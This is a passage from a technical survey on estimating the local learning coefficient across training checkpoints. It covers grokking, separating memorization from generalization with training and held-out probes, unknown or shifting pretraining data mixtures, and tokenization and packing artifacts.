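The coefficient is half the number of weights, minus ½ for each hidden unit, because a unit's incoming and outgoing weights can be rescaled without changing the network's output. For a fixed number of hidden units K, it grows linearly with p. With p = 53 and K = 100, it is 7,900. If a solution needs only 40 distinct units, the formula gives 3,160, provided that the reduced network also meets the conditions. A solution that does the same task with fewer units therefore has a lower coefficient.

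### Grokking seen from the training data

A network trained on part of the addition table often memorizes that part first and answers unseen questions correctly only much later. Researchers call this late generalization grokking. Training loss and accuracy barely change during the transition, but the LLC estimated on the training data is high while the network memorizes and falls as the test loss falls. Cullen and colleagues report that such LLC curves also track the start of generalization in their networks.

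They explain grokking as a move from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one with a lower LLC. They also note that Bayesian theory describes which solution is preferred as the number of examples grows, whereas in grokking the dataset stays fixed and only the number of training steps grows. The theory can rank the two solutions but cannot predict when training will move between them.

A held-out probe would not work as a substitute here, because a memorizing network is at a minimum of its training loss but far from a minimum of its loss on unseen questions. Guessing at random with p = 53 gives a loss of about 4 nats per question. At nβ = 22, an excess loss of that size could lower an estimate made without localization by 87.

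The training loss also has some slope while the network is still learning. One fix, mentioned earlier, is to restrict the sampler to directions orthogonal to the gradient by computing the gradient g at the checkpoint and removing the part of every sampling step that points along g. If the Hessian has only positive eigenvalues, the checkpoint is then a minimum within the remaining directions. In the earlier example with ten weights and an excess loss of 0.01, the ordinary estimate was −5. The restricted estimate is 9 × ½ = 4.5, which is ½ below the LLC at the nearby minimum because one direction is missing. The method made the curves for modular addition more robust. It does not help if the loss curves downward in other directions, and it leaves some of the slope in place if the gradient is estimated from too few examples.

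The LLC matches the test loss in that setup, but the weight norm, the overall size of the weights, follows nearly the same curve. This may be because shrinking the weights also lowers an LLC estimate that mostly measures curvature. In the earlier two-weight model, for example, curvature at a fixed level of confidence is proportional to a² + b². The LLC and the weight norm follow different curves in other models, but in that setup the LLC has not been shown to add information beyond the weight norm.

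Other statistics computed only on training data change with generalization. *Less is More* (2025) estimates the local dimension of a network's internal representations on training examples. In its grokking experiments, the dimension rose in every run, then dropped significantly only in the runs that went on to generalize.

Lakkapragada tested whether the LLC could help predict how long grokking takes. He trained 500 networks for p = 53 on 40% of the pairs, and 168 of them grokked. By analogy with chemical reactions, he proposed that the logarithm of the delay depends linearly on the change in free energy, which combines the training loss and the LLC. The fitted line had a negative slope and explained little of the variation.

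Lakkapragada considers this consistent with his hypothesis. However, his formula sets the slope equal to an inverse temperature, which would normally be positive. A second test on another toy model was inconclusive because the sign of the slope depended on how he detected the transitions. He also mentions a regression task in which a wide network that memorized had a lower LLC than a small model that generalized. The two had different architectures, so memorizing solutions may have higher LLCs only when compared with other solutions in the same network.

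### Training minus held-out

The natural way to separate memorization from general learning is to compute each statistic on both a training probe and a held-out probe at every checkpoint. No published study appears to have done this for the LLC across the checkpoints of a language model. Hoogland and colleagues came closest. They tracked the LLC through the training of a small language model, but only on a sample of text separate from the training data. The stage boundaries they found are therefore unlikely to come from memorized training examples, unless the sample contained duplicates of those examples.

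Pythia's records of what the model read at each step let a researcher separate the effect of training from the difficulty of the documents. The researcher could compare 10,000 documents that the model read between the checkpoints at steps 49,000 and 50,000 with 10,000 held-out documents that have no near-duplicates in the training data. At step 49,000 the model has read neither set, apart from earlier copies of the training documents, so any difference in loss between the sets reflects difficulty. The additional difference at step 50,000 is the effect of training.

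This design is also more precise. With the standard deviation and correlation used earlier, the difference between the two sets at one checkpoint has a standard error of 0.007 nats, almost as large as the 0.008 nats that memorization could contribute on average. Comparing how much each set changes between the two checkpoints reduces the standard error to 0.002 nats.

The LLC estimate can be higher on training data than on held-out data because memorized directions raise the training estimate or because a slope in the held-out loss lowers the held-out estimate. Sampling on the training data and evaluating on both probes removes the effect of the slope if the checkpoint is at a minimum of the training loss. The difference between the two estimates then measures how much more sharply the training loss curves than the held-out loss. In the example with a million training examples, it would equal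 the 11 units that the memorized subset adds at nβ = 22 and γ = 1. The result depends strongly on nβ and γ, so the comparison needs several values of nβ.

A boundary that appears only in the training curve would suggest memorization, while one that also appears in the held-out curve would suggest general learning or copies of training text in the held-out probe. The models of Wei and colleagues can be used to check for such copies, because the researchers removed training documents that matched the texts they planned to insert. Comparing texts that have 256 copies in the training data with texts that have none would show how repetition alone affects each statistic.

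## When the pretraining mixture is unknown or changes during training

To build a held-out probe for a language model, a researcher needs to know the pretraining mixture, meaning the sources the developers used and their proportions. Many developers do not publish the mixture, and many change it partway through a run. This is less of a problem for checkpoint statistics that a researcher can compute separately for each source and combine later.

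### Which statistics recombine

Let source s supply a share π_s of the tokens, and let L_s(w) be the population loss on that source. The loss on the mixture is an average over tokens, so

L_mix(w) = Σ π_s L_s(w).

Differentiating twice gives the same rule for the Hessian, H_mix = Σ π_s H_s, and for its trace. The rule is exact even if some passages could have come from either of two sources. The shares π_s must be fractions of tokens, not documents. If 1% of the documents are code files ten times as long as the rest, code makes up about 9% of the tokens.

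The largest eigenvalue of a mixture is not generally the average of its sources' largest eigenvalues. If two sources each have a largest curvature of 4 in the same direction, an equal mixture also has a largest eigenvalue of 4. If their sharp directions are perpendicular and each source is flat in the other's sharp direction, the mixture's largest eigenvalue is 2.

A made-up example with two sources shows why the separate values matter.

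| | Prose loss | Code loss | Mixture, 10% code | Mixture, 50% code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.90 | 2.50 |
| Later checkpoint | 2.80 | 2.50 | 2.77 | 2.65 |

If code makes up 10% of the tokens, the mixture loss falls by 0.13 nats, because the loss rises by 0.50 on code but falls by 0.20 on the rest. A researcher who doesn't know the mixture can still state that the change in mixture loss lies between −0.20 and +0.50 nats, and that the mixture loss rises if code makes up more than 29% of the tokens.

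The LLCs of the sources, by contrast, do not determine the LLC of the mixture, so the researcher has to run the sampler again for every new mixture. In the three-weight model from the section on singular learning theory, each kind of input alone gives an LLC of ½, and any mixture gives 1. If both sources instead constrain the same single weight, each gives ½ and so does the mixture.

When the mixture changes, it may be possible to reuse the old samples by recording the loss on each source at every sampled point w and reweighting each point by exp(−nβ[L_new(w) − L_old(w)]). The localization term cancels because both mixtures share it. This works only for small changes in a few directions. If the new mixture strengthens the total pull towards the checkpoint by 10% in 1,000 directions, the effective number of samples falls to about 1.6% of the original, so 20 chains of 200 steps would leave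 about 60 effective samples.

Another shortcut is to use the derivative behind the bracket experiment, the susceptibility introduced by Baker and colleagues. *Towards Spectroscopy* shows that the response to a small reweighting is a weighted average of the responses to individual tokens, so the token responses can be recombined like losses. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) also allows the derivative to be taken at distributions other than the training one. A researcher could therefore follow a large change in small steps, which may avoid a wrong prediction like the one Wang and Murfet got for one of their bracket datasets.

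### How a rare source fades from the estimate

Suppose one direction in weight space affects the loss only on a source with share π, where its curvature is h. Its curvature on the mixture is πh, and by the formula for the localized estimator it contributes

½ · nβπh / (nβπh + γ).

The table uses h = 1, nβ = 1000 and γ = 100.

| Share of the source, π | Contribution to the estimate | Contribution to the exact LLC |
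|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

The estimator recovers half of the true contribution when the share π equals γ/(nβh), which is 10% here. At smaller shares, the estimated contribution is roughly proportional to π.

Many real sources are this rare. The main pretraining mixture of a 32-billion-weight model from Marin, which develops language models in the open, was 2.27% code and 0.5% mathematical text from the Proofpile 2 dataset. A direction used only for the mathematical text would contribute 0.024 on a probe with these proportions, but 0.45 on a probe of that text alone. However, the checkpoint is less likely to be at a minimum of the loss on that text.

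A change in the mixture's proportions can also look like a change in the model. If a source's share drops from 10% to 1% and the researcher changes the probe to match, the estimate would fall by about 205 across 1,000 such directions, even if the weights stayed the same.

### Disclosed and undisclosed mixtures

Marin distinguishes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from open-source models, whose training code and data are also public. Its developers class Qwen and Gemma 3 as open-weight and say they do not know the details of either pretraining mixture. With an open-weight model, a researcher can compute any checkpoint statistic but may not know whether the probe data is training, held-out or out-of-distribution. With a closed model, a researcher can measure only the loss, and only if the provider returns token probabilities.

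| Models | Pretraining data | Planned data changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | Public | None |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Public | Three stages |
| Olmicro (2026) | Public | Three stages |
| Qwen3, Gemma 3 | Mixture undisclosed | Unknown |

Pythia has the simplest data history. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) chose it partly because all its models were trained on the data in the same public order. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds nine training runs for each of five model sizes, which brings the total to almost 7,000 checkpoints.

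*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) notes that Pythia has no official validation set, and excludes the 2.8-billion-parameter model because its checkpoints may not match the published data order. Biderman and colleagues replaced a preliminary version of the Pythia suite in March 2023, so older results may come from different weights.

*OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the seven domains in the pretraining data of Ai2's OLMo 2 and how much data each model was trained on. The models with 1 and 7 billion weights made one pass over 4 trillion tokens, while the 32-billion-weight model made 1.5 passes. Comparing training-probe losses across these sizes therefore mixes the effects of model size and repetition.

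The newest suite, announced in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, has five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Training for every size ends with 100 billion tokens of curated text and another 100 billion to extend the context length. These stages make up 32% of the smallest model's training but 4% of the largest model's. At 90% of training, the smallest model is in its final stage and the largest is still in pretraining, so researchers should compare the sizes stage by stage.

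### Inferring an undisclosed mixture

*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2024) recovers a mixture from the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Most tokenizers start from single bytes and repeatedly merge the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The published merge list therefore shows which pairs were most frequent in the tokenizer's training text.

Suppose one pair occurs 30 times per thousand in English and 5 times in code, while another never occurs in English and occurs 20 times per thousand in code. If the tokenizer merged the first pair earlier, then 30(1 − c) + 5c ≥ 20c, so the share of code, c, is at most two-thirds. Hayase and colleagues collect such inequalities from thousands of merges and find the proportions that violate them least.

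They tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. The typical error was 0.015 percentage points per language for mixtures of ten languages (a mean squared error of about 10^−7.66) and 1.3 points for mixtures of five domains, including books, web pages and code. When they estimated the pair frequencies of the ten languages from Wikipedia instead of web text like the tokenizer's training data, the error grew from 0.015 to 1.7 points.

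The method estimated that the tokenizer training data was 62.6% code for GPT-3.5, 57.5% code for the first Claude models and 39% non-English text for GPT-4o. But developers can train a tokenizer on a different mixture from the one they use for pretraining. The first LLaMA's developers reported 4.5% books and 82% web text for pretraining, while Hayase and colleagues inferred 23.1% books and 11.3% web text from its tokenizer and suggest that the tokenizer was trained on different data. Pythia and the first OLMo both reuse the tokenizer of an earlier model, GPT-NeoX, so their merge lists carry no information about their own mixtures.

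In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) infer the mixture from text the model generates. A classifier assigns each passage to a domain, and a correction accounts for domains that the classifier tends to confuse. They score the result by overlap, which is 100% minus half the sum of the absolute errors. With six domains, the overlap was 94–95% for three of the four main test models and 79% for the fourth. It was 62–66% for 17 domains of the Pile and 30% for 87 programming languages.

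High overlap can coexist with large errors for individual sources. The overlap for Olmo 3 was 86%.

| Source | Documented share (%) | Estimated share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 76.88 | 75.37 |
| Code | 7.06 | 12.38 |
| Books | 12.60 | 3.44 |
| Wikipedia | 0.04 | 8.31 |
| Scientific papers | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Question-and-answer sites | 2.60 | 0.40 |

For OLMo 2, whose documented mixture is 95.5% web text, a guess of 100% web would score 95.5%, better than the method's 89.2%.

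Such errors affect the loss less than the LLC estimate. If code has a loss 1 nat lower than web text, overestimating its share by 5.3 points shifts the mixture loss by about 0.05 nats. With the settings of the rare-source table, a direction used only for Wikipedia would contribute 0.002 to the LLC estimate at the documented share and 0.23 at the estimated share.

Luo and colleagues assume that the text a model generates within a domain resembles the training text from that domain. They warn that post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, may distort the mixture of domains in the generated text. The method also cannot detect domains outside its fixed list.

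Other researchers estimate the data mixture from the model's weights. *WARP* (2026) estimates the domains used to fine-tune a model, and *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) predicts the proportions of three corpora in the training data of models with 90,000 to 150,000 weights. Neither paper tests its method on the pretraining mixture of a large model.

### Changes within a run

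Pretraining now often ends with a phase of selected text, usually called mid-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a stage of 100 billion tokens from a new pool that is at least 19% synthetic mathematics and 10% code. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists the model's checkpoints by stage. The first stage ends at step 1,413,814, and the step count restarts in each later stage, so a checkpoint labelled "step 8,000" could belong to any of the three stages.

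*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a less abrupt change of mixture for two Japanese models. During mid-training, half of the sampling weight stayed on the old mixture and half went to a new corpus, whose pool includes about 490 billion tokens of synthetic text from a code collection.

In *Closing the Loop* (2026), the mid-training mixture contains the training questions from several benchmarks, including the grade-school mathematics set GSM8K. Those questions are out-of-distribution probes until step 100,000 and training data afterward. Their loss could fall sharply after the switch because the model memorizes them.

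The results of a training probe also depend on where its batches fell in the run. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026) use the finished model to compute the loss on every training batch, in training order. This curve shows how well the model retained each batch, and they report that optimizer settings predict its shape. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025), an earlier account of this work, found that in a model with 610 million weights the best place for high-quality data was the low point of the curve, not the end of training.

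### Boundaries that come from the data

When the mixture changes, training minimizes a different loss, and the weights move towards a different minimum. Statistics computed on a fixed probe set may then show a boundary that comes from the data schedule and would not have appeared if training had continued on the old mixture.

The straight-line model from the section on singular learning theory provides a numerical example of this. Suppose phase one uses that section's 90:10 mixture of inputs below and above 1, and phase two uses its equal mixture. The best slopes are again 1.125 and 1.5, respectively. The table gives the loss on each probe minus the minimum loss for that probe.

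| Probe | End of phase one | End of phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs between 0 and 1 | 0.023 | 0.094 |
| Inputs between 1 and 2 | 0.271 | 0.013 |
| Phase-one mixture | 0 | 0.038 |
| Phase-two mixture | 0.094 | 0 |

The loss on a fixed probe from phase one rises. At nβ = 22 and without localization, the LLC estimate on that probe falls from 0.5 to −0.3, then levels off. A method that places stage boundaries where the curve is flat would find a new stage, although the model still has one weight and a true LLC of ½.

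Marin documents an 8-billion-weight model whose developers changed the pretraining mixture three times, after about 3.8, 4.8 and 11.1 trillion tokens, as new data and computing time became available. At the first change, the loss on a fixed probe of English web text rose substantially. The developers also began to lower the learning rate then, but the absence of such a rise when they lowered it again after the third change suggests that the data was the cause. They suspect that the new web text was formatted differently from the probe, but did not investigate.

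The training data can also change while the mixture stays the same. Near step 190,000 of Marin's 32-billion-parameter run, the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, while the validation losses did not change. The loader was drawing the planned share from each source, but its shuffling method moved through each source in jumps of a fixed size. If the jumps are very small or very large and the files are not already shuffled, consecutive batches contain related documents. The developers restarted from step 160,000 with a better shuffle, and the shift disappeared. They also changed the mathematical data, so the restart alone does not show that the shuffle caused the shift, but the stable validation losses make it the more likely explanation.

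Several checks separate these cases from a genuine stage of learning:

- **Logged data order.** The researcher marks every data change on the plot and measures training in tokens. The 8-billion-weight Marin run went from about 4 to 17 million tokens per step, which alone would bend a curve plotted against steps.
- **A probe matched to each phase.** The researcher computes the statistic on both the old and the new probe at the last checkpoint before the change. The weights are identical, so any difference comes from the probe.
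- **Per-source curves.** If sources with a growing share improve just after the change while sources with a shrinking share get worse, the new mixture is the likely cause.
- **A control run.** The researcher continues training from the same checkpoint on the old mixture. A boundary that appears in both runs does not come from the new data.

A full control is possible for OLMo 2. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) restarts the 1-billion-weight model from its last pretraining checkpoint, with the saved optimizer state, and replays the second stage. The published configuration and random seed fix the order of that stage's 51 billion tokens. Each position in that order holds either the original chunk of text or a chosen substitute.

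If a phase recurs across models trained on different mixtures, one developer's data schedule is unlikely to have caused it. Repeating a run with new random seeds is a weaker check because every seed follows the same schedule. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) includes Amber and Crystal, two 7-billion-weight models from one developer, which were trained mostly on natural language and on code-oriented data respectively. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares models including Pythia and versions of GPT-2 trained on a different web corpus.

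### Tokenization, context length and packing

Different tokenizers turn the same text into different model input. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) uses the same documents for three model families, but the token sequences match only within a family. Loss per token is not comparable between models whose tokenizers split the text differently. If one model's tokenizer splits 1,000 bytes into 250 tokens and its average loss is 2.8 nats per token, while another's splits them into 200 tokens and its average loss is 3.3, the second model has the higher loss per token but the lower loss per byte (0.66 nats against 0.70).

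Small formatting differences between probes and training data can have large effects on the loss. When Marin's developers lengthened the low-learning-rate periods in the 8-billion-parameter run, the loss fell on some probes and rose markedly on others, including posts from online forums. They traced the rise to a space at the end of every text in those probes, which the training data lacked. The model had learned more firmly that such spaces were unlikely.

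A longer context lowers the average loss because the model predicts later tokens from more text. Suppose the loss is 3.0 nats on the first 1,000 tokens of a sequence and 2.5 on the rest. The average is 2.63 for sequences of 4,000 tokens and 2.53 for sequences of 16,000, so the recorded training loss drops by 0.09 when the length changes, even with the same weights. LLM-jp-4 went from 4,096 to 16,384 and then 65,536 tokens during mid-training. A fixed-length probe avoids this drop, but a short one cannot detect what the model learns about distant text.

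Packing places several documents in one sequence to fill the context, so the start of a document may follow unrelated text. The Pythia models trained on deduplicated data made about one and a half passes over it. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* points out that the second pass used the same documents, but not necessarily in the same sequences. A training probe rebuilt from documents alone may therefore contain contexts that never appeared in training.

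In one case, a probe's format determined whether it counted as training data. Marin's developers accidentally included GSM8K test questions in the last phase of their first 32-billion-parameter training run. The leaked copies lacked the calculator annotations that a standard evaluation includes in its worked solutions. Under that evaluation, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model because it had come to assign the annotations very low probability. It did much better on the same questions with the annotations removed.
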